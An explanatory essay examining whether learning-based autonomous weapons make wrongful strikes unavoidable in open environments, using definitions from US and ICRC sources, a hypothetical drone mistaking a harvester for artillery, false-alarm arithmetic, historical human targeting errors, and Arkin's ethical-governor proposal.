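# Whether learning-based autonomous weapons make errors unavoidable in open environments

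## Learning weapons, open environments and the argument for unavoidable error

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, chiefly to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer designs are learning-based, meaning that they rely on software whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out line by line. One argument against such weapons is that nobody can list in advance everything a weapon may meet in an open environment, such as a town or a farm road, so no set of written rules can cover it. A weapon that relies on learning instead, the argument goes, will sometimes attack the wrong thing in ways that nobody controls, so nobody can fairly be held responsible. If the argument is sound, better engineering will not solve the problem, because the errors result from using learning in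 open environments.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The usual starting point for defining autonomous weapons is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs them in the US armed forces. It counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, the system can select and attack targets with no "further intervention by an operator". The system still counts as autonomous if an operator watches it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

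The Congressional Research Service, which briefs US legislators, notes that whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what the human does and very little on how sophisticated the machine is. It also notes that international forums have no agreed definition of such weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) uses nearly the same wording as the US definition. It adds that the person who launches the weapon cannot fix the target beforehand, because the strike is triggered when the weapon's surroundings match a generalised target profile.

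Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it is permitted to do as well as what it can do. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security in July 2026, gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each attack. If standing orders dropped that requirement, the same drones would be autonomous weapons rather than semi-autonomous ones.

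Autonomy does not require learning either. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars from the early 1990s, which arguably makes it autonomous by the American test. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites a count from *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In that count, 154 existing systems had autonomy in some part of targeting, and 49 of them met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Those 49 generally ran on simple rule-based software. Chatham House, a London policy institute, instead calls a system automated if it follows if-then rules and autonomous only if it makes probabilistic guesses from sensor data. The American usage has the advantage of separating who picks the target from how engineers built the targeting software.

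### What the software learns and what people write

Machine learning usually supplies only part of a weapon's software, most often the part that recognises objects. To build that part, engineers collect many labelled images and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its labels match the ones supplied. They use this method because nobody can write down, in pixel values, what a howitzer looks like from above at dusk under camouflage netting. The finished recogniser takes an image and outputs a label with a score, such as "howitzer, 0.93".

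The recogniser operates within rule-based control, a set of conditions and actions that people wrote in advance. These rules typically set where the weapon may fly, what score it needs before it may fire, and when it must break off. Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told* reports a witness telling the British House of Lords that developers have to script what the weapon should do in which context, while the learned components typically sense the surroundings and the target profile. The witness meant this as a criticism, because a scripted decision may not suit the context in which it takes effect.

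Engineers normally finish training the software before use, then freeze it, test it, and copy the same version into every weapon. A frozen recogniser still gives different outputs for different scenes, but its parameters don't change during a campaign. In-mission learning changes the software after the weapon is activated, for instance by adjusting its parameters according to how earlier attacks went. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that self-adaptive systems may alter their own operating parameters beyond what operators can monitor or control. This concern applies fully to in-mission learning, but much less obviously to a frozen recogniser.

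In-mission learning would also fit badly with American policy. A US Department of Defense directive requires further testing when a system changes after its initial operational tests, and a new high-level review when its algorithms differ substantially from the approved ones. A weapon that altered its recogniser in flight would be attacking with untested software. The directive also requires that people be able to reprogram a weapon quickly on new data, but that learning happens between missions, when testers can examine the result.

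Freezing also has a drawback. Mass-produced weapons carry virtually identical hardware and software, as Corvinák's *Lethal autonomy, machine learning operation and predictability* (2025) points out, so a single fault can affect a whole fleet and do far more damage than one soldier's similar mistake. However, testers have a chance of reproducing a fault that is present in every copy.

As of mid-2026, learned functions in weapons used in war mostly helped with target recognition and navigation. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that both uses are routine in Ukraine. It says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone and that Russia's V2U has come closest. The V2U's level of autonomy is disputed. Just Security relays reports that it can perceive, select and attack targets with no operator involved, and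 CSIS elsewhere describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. Al-Monitor's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that, as of August 2026, experts had not confirmed any use of a fully autonomous weapon directly against people.

### Closed and open settings

A ship's defence against incoming missiles works in a nearly closed setting. Over open water, few objects fly towards a ship fast, low and on a steady closing course. Programmers can write conditions on speed, height and heading that pick out missiles and very little else, and the crew can switch the system off. The ICRC found in 2019 that existing autonomous weapons mostly operated under similar limits. They attacked objects and vehicles, at sea or around military bases, usually for short periods and with a person able to intervene. American policy reflects the same contrast by not requiring the special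 high-level review for operator-supervised weapons that defend ships, bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they target equipment and not people.

A town with traffic is an open environment, meaning that the objects, people and events it may contain cannot be listed in advance. There may be delivery vans, ambulances, scaffolders carrying long pipes, or a tank transporter hired by a film crew. A lorry may also carry shells in the morning and families in the afternoon, so whether it is a legitimate target can change within hours. The ship's environment is open to some degree too, since a friendly aircraft can stray into a missile's flight path, but the town's is much more so. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting from places where civilians are mostly absent to a wider range of environments and targets.

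One imaginary mission will serve to test each step of the argument. A commander orders a drone to find and strike self-propelled artillery, that is, heavy guns mounted on tracked armoured vehicles, inside a square ten kilometres on a side, for one hour. The square also holds tracked farm machines, lorries and civilians. The drone's recogniser is learned and frozen. Its written rules let it fire only inside the square, only within the hour, only at an object that the recogniser labels as self-propelled artillery with a score above 0.9, and only if the recogniser finds no person within fifty metres. (The two thresholds are invented, for illustration.)

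By the American definition, this drone is an autonomous weapon because "self-propelled artillery in this square" names a class of target, not a specific group. Had the commander picked out one battery of guns on a reconnaissance photograph, the drone might have counted as semi-autonomous, though the distinction can become unclear during a mission. In an example from Just Security, a drone swarm is sent against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time it arrives. If the drones then search for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the original human judgement arguably no longer covers what they attack.

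Suppose a combine harvester on rubber tracks is standing at the edge of a field with its unloading pipe swung out. From above and at an angle, it looks like a large hull on tracks with a long tube, and the recogniser labels it "self-propelled artillery" with a score of 0.94. The harvester is inside the square, forty minutes of the hour have passed, and the camera cannot see the driver, who is asleep in the cab. All the written conditions are met, so the drone strikes.

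This is a wrongful strike, meaning an attack on a person or object that the weapon's users did not intend to attack or may not lawfully attack. The Department of Defense uses a nearly equivalent term, "unintended engagement". Its directive lists human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield among the things that can make a weapon fail. The argument concerns only unanticipated situations. In the harvester case, the written rules worked exactly as their programmers intended, but the recogniser's output was wrong and the rules passed the error on.

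### Three duties under the law of war

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, places three duties on those who attack. Distinction requires them to tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage anticipated. Precautions require them to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

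The drone makes it harder to comply with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Mistaking the harvester for a gun is the simplest kind of distinction failure, because it concerns only what an object is. People are harder to classify. The ICRC says machines have great difficulty recognising whether someone is surrendering, injured or taking a direct part in the fighting, partly because this depends heavily on context and can change fast. A gun crew can cease to be a lawful target within seconds by climbing out with raised hands. Proportionality requires the commander to forecast the effects of an attack before launch, when nobody yet knows where or when it will happen. The witness in the Lords stressed that commanders must anticipate these effects even though they do not fully control the attack. As for precautions, a human pilot who noticed wheat stubble behind the "gun"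 could turn away, but the drone will break off only for reasons that its programmers thought to include and its recogniser can detect.

### The argument in six premises

With these terms in place, the argument against learning-based weapons goes as follows.

1. Open environments contain situations that nobody listed in advance.
2. Rules written in advance cannot cover those situations.
3. A weapon for open environments must therefore learn.
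4. Learned behaviour errs on unfamiliar cases.
5. When a weapon adapts its means to a fixed goal, those errors pass beyond anyone's control.
6. People answer only for what they control.

Therefore no one answers for the weapon's errors.

The first premise is much older than computers. *Meaningful human command* (2023) quotes the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that no model of the art of war can support a commander at every moment, because talent operates outside the rules. A scenario in the Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* gives a smaller and more telling example. An autonomous weapon fires a rocket-propelled grenade at a house to kill snipers and kills ten civilians instead. Soldiers who had fought in the area would have known that snipers were unlikely to use the house, because glare from a nearby glass building spoils the view at the hours when patrols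 pass. Nobody had programmed the weapon to account for the glare. The scenario is invented, so it is no guide to how often such errors happen, but it shows that the missing fact can be an ordinary one that any programmer could have written a rule for, had anyone thought of it.

"Must" in the third premise is too strong. *Algorithmic fog of war* describes how incentives for automation push military AI towards complex tasks and unstructured environments, which in turn call for more opaque models. But a commander can resist these incentives by keeping the weapon at sea or reducing the area it operates in. The premise holds only once someone has decided to use an autonomous weapon in an open environment.

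"Learn" is also ambiguous. The failure of written rules is a reason to want a recogniser trained on many examples, but it is not yet a reason for learning during a mission, because a recogniser that stays fixed after training would be enough. *Machine Learning Weapons* (2020) credits machine learning systems with a developing ability to adapt to uncertainties in their environment, which could describe either a fixed program responding to a new scene or a program that changes itself.

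The ambiguity weakens the argument at the fifth premise. With a fixed goal and adaptive means, people set the objective and the machine chooses how to reach it. CSIS says militaries next need systems that, given a goal, plan their route, find the target and choose how to strike. The artillery drone could do much of that with frozen software, picking its own search path and angle of approach within limits that people had set and tested. If it also rewrote its recogniser in flight, the case that its errors were beyond control would be far stronger. The argument establishes a need for trained software, but its alarm comes from software that changes itself, and it does not justify the move from one to the other.

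Even if every premise is true, the first four show only that a wrongful strike will happen eventually, not how often such strikes will happen or whether people can limit their number. The last two premises are meant to show that such errors create what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for someone to blame but no one meets the conditions for blame. That step works only if "control" means the same thing in both premises. The commander controlled the size of the square, the time allowed, and whether the drone took off, but not the score that the recogniser would give one harvester in one field.

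## What it means to call an error unavoidable

The argument's fourth premise is that learned software makes errors on unfamiliar cases and that such cases will keep arising in an open environment. Whether this makes wrongful strikes unavoidable depends on which errors the premise covers and on what "unavoidable" means.

### Four kinds of error

The artillery drone could strike the wrong thing for four different reasons. In a sensor error, the data are bad before the recogniser receives them, for instance because low sun has washed out half the image. In a classification error, the image is good but the label is wrong, as with the harvester. In a legal error, the recogniser correctly labels a gun but the attack is unlawful, perhaps because the crew are surrendering. In a fault, the decision to fire is correct, but a stuck fin or a coding mistake then sends the warhead into the farmhouse next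 door.

These errors need different remedies, so a better camera would not have saved the harvester's driver, and more pictures of harvesters would not free a stuck fin. The argument against learning-based weapons is mostly about classification errors and the legal errors that arise when software has to judge what people are doing.

Legal errors are hard to count because the same strike can be lawful for one attacker and unlawful for another. The treaty rule protects anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight through surrender, wounds or unconsciousness. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) compares soldiers clearing a trench with a helicopter crew supporting them. The soldiers can often see and hear that an enemy is helpless, and must then hold their fire. The crew usually cannot tell, and the law does not require them to. The article also argues that surrendering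 soldiers must make their intention plain by laying down their arms and raising their hands, and that machines can already recognise such gestures reliably.

A mistaken strike is not always illegal, either. In another of the article's examples, an anti-tank weapon operates in an area with civilian construction vehicles, some of which match its target profile. The attack may still be lawful if destroying the enemy's armour is important enough, no more discriminating weapon is available, and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. Hitting a bulldozer would be a wrongful strike, because nobody intended it, but that alone would not make the weapon unlawful.

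### Three claims in one word

"Error is an inevitable part of using autonomous machines in conflicts," according to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*. That could mean any of three things:

1. Over many uses, some error will occur.
2. Nobody could have prevented this particular error.
3. No design and no limit on use could lower the rate of error.

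The fourth premise supports only claim 1. But the conclusion that nobody is accountable for a wrongful strike requires something closer to claim 2, and the conclusion that better engineering will not help requires claim 3.

Claim 1 can be true even if claim 2 is false of every error. The commander could have prevented the harvester strike by asking whether the harvest had started, or the programmers could have prevented it by requiring a second look from a lower angle. Once the problem with harvesters is fixed, the next mistake might involve an irrigation rig. That mistake would be preventable too, but nobody could have listed every such mistake in advance.

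Claim 2 does not establish claim 3 either. *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (Müller 2016) gives the example of a bridge that collapses in an earthquake stronger than its engineers could have expected. If the engineers took due care, we call the deaths accidental and hold nobody responsible. Yet they work to a tolerance that society tries to keep as small as practical, and a stricter standard would mean fewer collapses. Müller also describes the side effects of medicines as "unavoidable", meaning that some patients will suffer them, not that their number cannot be reduced.

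Military evidence also counts against claim 3, at least for human forces. CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, describes how the international force in Afghanistan changed its procedures from 2009. Planners gave more weight to the risk of civilian casualties, and troops studied normal civilian activity in an area as a baseline for their judgements. The available data suggest that civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions.

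### How small error rates add up

Claim 1 follows from arithmetic. Suppose the ten-kilometre square holds 10 self-propelled guns and 990 other objects that the recogniser might confuse with them, and the commander sends enough drones to attack everything the recogniser labels as a gun. Suppose also that the recogniser detects 95% of the guns and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it classifies 1% of non-targets as targets. (These figures are invented too.) On average, the drones will make 9.5 correct strikes (95% of 10) and 9.9 wrongful ones (1% of 990). More than half of the strikes are wrongful, even though the recogniser classifies 99% of the non-targets correctly.

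This happens because non-targets outnumber targets by 99 to 1. In a tank battle with 500 targets and 500 non-targets, the same recogniser would produce 475 correct strikes and 5 wrongful ones, so about one strike in a hundred would be wrongful. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a commander who does not know roughly the ratio of non-targets to targets in the area.

Now suppose engineers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%. The expected number of wrongful strikes falls to 0.99. Each non-target has a 99.9% chance of avoiding a false alarm, so the chance that all 990 avoid one is 0.999^990, or about 37%. That leaves about a 63% chance of at least one wrongful strike. In general, with a false-alarm rate *f* and *n* non-targets, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

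| False-alarm rate | Non-targets in the area | Expected wrongful strikes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 9.9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 0.99 | about 63% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 0.099 | about 9% |
| 0.001% | 990 | 0.0099 | about 1% |

In the third row, the commander picks an area with a tenth as many non-targets. In the fourth, engineers improve the recogniser a hundredfold. Either change makes a wrongful strike far less likely on any one mission, contrary to claim 3. But over a hundred missions with the recogniser in the fourth row, the chance of at least one wrongful strike rises back to about 63%.

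The last column assumes that false alarms are independent, so a false alarm on one object makes a false alarm on another neither more nor less likely. That is rarely true of real scenes. Suppose the 990 non-targets come in 33 groups of 30 identical vehicles, and the recogniser gets either a whole group right or a whole group wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the expected number of wrongful strikes is still 0.99, but the chance of having any falls from 63% to about 3%, and each group the recogniser gets wrong leads to 30 wrongful strikes.

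Even claim 1 fails if the error rate keeps falling fast enough. If a force had a 10% chance of a wrongful strike in its first year and halved that chance every year, its chance of ever making one would stay below 20%. Nobody has offered evidence that any armed force is sustaining such a decline, so claim 1 is a safe assumption in practice.

### People make these errors too

This arithmetic also applies to people. A gunner who looks at 990 lorries has a false-alarm rate too, and people have made bad mistakes even when they had plenty of information and, in some cases, time.

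Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. The platoon was twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. These sources all agreed, so Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded the soldier.

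The independence assumption may matter here too. Three reports are much stronger evidence than one only if their errors are independent, and tired soldiers who all expect the enemy from one direction may well make the same mistake. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat.

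On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighter pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, where a coalition was keeping Iraqi aircraft out. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, describes how it happened. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives. The crew of an American radar plane knew the helicopters were in the area, but the fighter pilots did not. The pilots twice reported unknown radar contacts to the radar plane, and nobody there told them about the Black Hawks. The pilots also tried to identify the helicopters electronically, but failed. Each pilot then made a single pass to look at the helicopters, too fast and too far away to have much chance of seeing the markings.

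The lead pilot took the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet-built type. The second pilot could not identify them but did not say so when the lead pilot asked for confirmation. The pilots fired one missile each and killed all 26 people aboard. The helicopter crews heard none of the radio traffic because they were on a different frequency. Officials of the operation later told GAO that the helicopters had posed no threat and that the pilots had no need to hurry.

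This was a classification error, and claim 2 is false of it. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer, blamed "a series of avoidable errors" and the failure of safeguards. Within a day, commanders had added helicopter flight times to pilots' daily orders, and hundreds of other corrections followed. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) cites an inquiry that found 130 human errors behind the accident. With so many errors, there must have been several points at which one person acting correctly would have saved the helicopters.

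Time pressure cannot explain the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, which killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than twenty people. NATO was bombing Yugoslavia to stop the country's campaign in Kosovo, and the CIA had proposed the headquarters of a military supply agency as a target. The CIA's director gave Congress the agency's account in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999). The CIA had a street address but needed coordinates. None of the three maps it consulted showed the headquarters, so an intelligence officer estimated the position with a land-navigation technique that gives only approximate results. The estimated position was that of the embassy, some 300 metres from the headquarters.

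The checks then failed one after another. Military and intelligence databases still listed the embassy at its old site four miles away, so a search for sensitive buildings near the target found none. Reviewers checked the coordinates against a database, a test Tenet called circular. Some CIA employees knew where the embassy was, but nobody consulted them. One officer, who had no part in the operation, remembered that the headquarters stood a block away and telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the attack. By the time he raised the matter again, the aircraft was on its way. Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* reported that Beijing did not accept this explanation.

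John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, testified alongside Tenet. He distinguished the bombing from cases in which a pilot under fire misidentifies a target or a weapon goes astray, because here the crew and the hardware had done what their commanders wanted. An autonomous weapon given the same coordinates would have hit the same building. Hamre also separated claims 1 and 2 when he promised that this mistake would never happen again in these circumstances but said that he could not promise an end to mistakes.

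A similar mistake happened again on 28 February 2026, when a strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to the American broadcaster KEYT. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites reports that American investigators had provisionally traced the attack to outdated targeting data, and treats this as a failure to take all feasible precautions. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of later American reporting, adds that an analyst had noticed as early as 2019 that the former military site had changed, but recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

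### Better than soldiers, though not perfect

If people also err, a weapon that sometimes errs may still be an improvement. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known defender of this view. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he argues that a machine should follow the law of war better than human soldiers do, without performing its mission worse. Arkin does not expect such machines ever to be "perfectly ethical". But he argues that if they meet this standard, they save civilian lives, and there may even be a moral duty to use them.

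Arkin gives several reasons for optimism. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target's identity is uncertain, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot first. It can combine data from more sensors faster than a person can, and it feels neither anger nor fear. Engineers can also design it to avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The pilots who shot down the Black Hawks may have made the same mistake.

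Arkin wants such weapons used only in narrow situations and alongside human soldiers. In his prototype, written rules would restrain the weapon. He thinks the standard is attainable "but not soon and not easily", and supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. Heller (2023) is more confident, arguing that critics compare machines with an idealised human who sees accurately and stays calm, and that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do. Technology and Society accepts the comparison with humans but puts the burden of proof on manufacturers and armed forces, who would have to show by rigorous testing that a weapon is significantly better than people in similar circumstances.

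One objection is that an average error rate does not show who bears the errors. Suppose human crews make ten wrongful strikes in a season, five on townspeople and five on farmers. Drones replace them and make six, all on farmers, because their recognition software mistakes farm machines for guns. The total has fallen by 40%, but strikes on farmers have risen from five to six. Whether this distribution of risk is fair is a moral question that cannot be settled from the total. Researchers can at least report errors by group. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models on simulated military decisions, calculates the average number of strikes on purely civilian targets both over all 30 simulations and for each region. The objection does not defeat Arkin's standard, but a weapon would have to meet it for each group at risk, not only overall.

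The other objection is more damaging for now, because nobody has measured a comparable human error rate. Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a US Army survey in Iraq, according to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, and that survey dealt with war crimes that troops admitted. Many of those crimes were presumably deliberate. A machine without anger might commit no atrocities and still bomb harvesters by mistake, so a low rate of atrocities is no evidence about the rate of mistaken strikes.

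Estimates of how often honest mistakes occur depend heavily on what one counts. Hamre told Congress that NATO had flown over 9,300 strike sorties against more than 900 targets in Yugoslavia, with about 30 cases of unintended damage. That is roughly 0.3% of sorties or 3% of targets. He also said that the system for locating targets had worked for 99.9% of them, which fits the number of targets only if one counts the Chinese embassy as the single failure. None of these figures is a false-alarm rate, because nobody recorded how many non-targets the pilots and analysts had correctly rejected.

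The closest thing to a direct comparison between people and machines involves Maven, the US military's AI targeting system. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are old for a fast-moving technology, and they measure recognition, not strikes. They also combine missed targets with false alarms, and only false alarms lead to wrongful strikes.

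Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a reply to Heller, doubts that anyone could make a clean comparison between humans and machines. Armed forces mostly use AI in combination with people, so many errors have both human and machine causes. The Minab school strike is an example. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March 2026 that its sources blamed people. By September, according to 凤凰网, investigators had found that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

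Bo is right about systems like that one, but the objection is weaker for the artillery drone, which chooses its targets after launch with nobody approving each strike. Testers could show the same scenes to the drone's recogniser and to trained soldiers, give both the same time to decide, and count the false alarms of each. The result would cover only the scenes the testers thought to include, and they could never include every scene that might occur in an open environment.

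## Whether rules can cover every situation

The argument's second premise, that rules written in advance cannot cover situations nobody listed, is false if read literally. The rule "do not fire unless certain conditions hold" covers every situation, because anything that turns up in the artillery drone's square either meets the conditions or does not, even if no programmer has ever imagined it. Programmers would call "do not fire" the default, meaning the output that applies unless something triggers a different one.

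The drone was already set to hold fire unless every condition for firing was met when it struck the harvester. Its rules covered the situation but gave the wrong answer. A situation the rules don't list is dangerous only if it meets all of those conditions, and most do not. For example, a hot-air balloon landing in the square would be unexpected, but it would not cause the drone to fire. The dispute is therefore about whether written conditions can give the right answer, and whether a machine can tell when those conditions hold.

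In the harvester strike, the rule "Fire only at self-propelled artillery" was sensible, but the drone mistook a farm machine for a gun. The rules themselves could fail even when the drone identifies its target correctly. Suppose it recognises a real gun, the crew are out of sight inside, and the camera clearly shows a white sheet tied to the barrel. The drone fires on the surrendering crew because every written condition is met and nobody wrote one about white sheets.

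Programmers can always add another condition that must be met before a drone fires. An extra condition never widens the set of situations in which the drone fires, so programmers can make the rules as cautious as they like. Caution also leads to missed targets. A drone that never fires will never make a wrongful strike, but the guns it did not destroy may go on shelling a town. It is hard to write rules that prevent wrongful strikes and still let the weapon do its job.

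### Arkin's veto

Arkin's case for weapons that behave better than soldiers depends on writing such conditions down, which he has tried to do. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that he proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years. He spent the first year on a survey of military people, roboticists and policymakers, the second on design, and the third on building and testing a prototype.

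FoAM's *robot ethics* reproduces part of the abstract of Arkin's 2007 report, which lists four components of a robot design. One suppresses an unethical action after the robot has proposed it, and another builds ethical limits into the robot's behaviour from the start. A third, emotion-like component adjusts the robot after it has acted unethically, and the fourth advises operators about who is responsible for using it.

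The component that suppresses actions is the one that matters here. Arkin calls it an ethical governor, after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines running within safe limits. The weapon's ordinary control software proposes an attack, and the governor then works through four steps:

1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target has been identified with enough certainty" or "the target is near a medical facility".
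2. It checks these statements against a list of prohibitions, which come from the law of war and from the orders for the mission. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It checks a list of obligations, meaning orders that require the use of force. If none applies, it also blocks the attack.
4. It searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that would destroy the target with the least damage to anything else. If even the best combination would do too much damage for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.

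One prohibition in the prototype protects cultural property. It is written in logical form and bars the weapon from firing if the target has been identified and is close to a cultural landmark. Arkin told Robohub, a robotics website, that much of his work uses first-order predicate logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. He thought the logic did not need to be deep, because the rules are "so explicit in many cases".

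Arkin's governor is a more elaborate "do not fire unless" rule, since an attack must violate no prohibition and satisfy at least one obligation. In the conclusion of his report, reprinted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008), Arkin describes these first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

The governor would not have saved the harvester's driver. The recogniser's score is above the threshold, so "the target has been identified" counts as true. There is no landmark, hospital or visible person nearby, so no prohibition applies. The commander has ordered attacks on artillery, so there is an obligation to attack. Little else stands in the field, so the expected damage is low, and the governor permits the attack. Arkin and his colleagues stated that they assumed accurate target identification would become possible despite the confusion of battle. Their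 design shows how to apply the rules to a description of the scene, but does not specify how the weapon gets a correct one.

### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) offers two objections to autonomous weapons that are meant to hold however good the technology becomes. The first, as the blog Philosophical Disquisitions summarises it, is that autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement because nobody can codify it, that is, reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles. On this argument, a weapon would need such a list because a robot runs on instructions that its designers specify.

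Purves and colleagues argue mainly that nobody can codify moral judgement. They draw on the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, there will always be cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that moral judgement responds to the particulars of each case, without using any general principles. Even philosophers who believe in principles often add that people need judgement to apply them.

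The rule against attacking people who surrender shows why this view is attractive, because each exception a programmer adds seems to leave another case uncovered. A programmer writes "do not fire if the crew show a white flag". Then one crew shows a flag while its gun keeps firing, so the programmer adds an exception. Another crew shows a flag and its gun fires once more, but only because a shell was already in the breech and a frightened loader pulled the cord.

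However, such cases do not prove that a complete code is impossible. McDowell himself claims only that one is implausible, and Philosophical Disquisitions finds this claim plausible but too uncertain to settle whether states may deploy a weapon. Purves and colleagues reply that their claims about morality and machines, if true, are true of every future machine too. This answers the objection that they are only criticizing present technology, but it does not make their claims more certain.

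Philosophical Disquisitions also points out that engineers might not need written rules. They could train a machine on a large set of sample judgements and let it infer its own principles, or one day copy the workings of a human brain in silicon. This is an awkward reply to the wider argument against learning-based weapons, because it hands moral judgement to learned software, which the third premise says a weapon for open environments must rely on.

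The objection also doesn't establish how often a weapon without moral judgement would go wrong. Purves and colleagues distinguish between empirical mistakes, such as taking a harvester for a gun, practical mistakes, such as firing too late, and moral mistakes, in which the weapon has the facts right but reaches the wrong verdict. They accept that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people. Philosophical Disquisitions gives a hypothetical example in which a soldier with sound moral judgement picks an inappropriate target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, while a weapon with no moral judgement picks one 5% of the time. The people at risk seem to have little reason to prefer the soldier.

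Purves and colleagues concede some of this, then rely on their second objection, that anyone who kills in war must do so for the right reasons. They imagine a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending itself. He obeys every law of war, but only because he likes following orders, and he doesn't care about the suffering he causes. They argue that anyone uneasy about sending him to fight should be equally uneasy about sending a machine.

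Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, replies that driverless cars also make life-and-death decisions without moral reasons, and few people want to ban them for it. Purves and colleagues had expected this comparison and answer that cars exist for peaceful purposes and rarely have to make lethal decisions. Dombrovszki thinks the difference in frequency is much smaller if one counts only accidental killings of civilians, since enemy fighters are legitimate targets. He adds that commanders carry the responsibility in an army, so it may be enough for them to have the right intentions. He thinks the resemblance to a sociopath who follows orders is what armies want from such a machine.

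This exchange is about motives, so it doesn't affect the claim about codification. The weapon's reasons don't change the outcome for a harvester driver it kills. But Dombrovszki's comparison with driving is relevant to rules, because driving involves many unwritten ones. A police officer waves cars through a red light, other drivers ignore the signs, and keeping strictly to the speed limit can be a nuisance. If unwritten rules were enough reason to keep machines out of war, they should also be enough reason to keep them off the streets.

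The weapon's task seems easier than the car's in one way, because a drone in doubt can usually hold its fire, whereas a car in doubt cannot always stop safely. It seems harder in another, because most road users want others to understand what they are doing, and soldiers often don't. Dombrovszki accepts that deception is normal in war but says that everyone has an interest in a clear line between fighters and civilians. Guerrillas who fight in civilian clothes probably don't share that interest.

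### Three difficulties in following the law

A weapon might not need moral judgement if it could at least follow the law. Schieman (2024), who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues in *LAWS and the Law* that following the law is also much harder than it looks. He describes three difficulties but does not claim that any of them is impossible to overcome.

One difficulty is that laws contain very different kinds of rules. An instruction to a simple computer, such as "if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape to the right", is at one extreme. It leaves nothing to interpret, but guiding even moderately complicated behaviour takes an enormous number of such instructions, and an operating system may contain 100 million lines of them. A moral rule such as "always treat people with respect" is at the other extreme, since it applies almost everywhere and mentions no particular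 act. Rules also differ in whether they require an action or only permit it. The rules of chess, for example, require white to move first but make castling optional.

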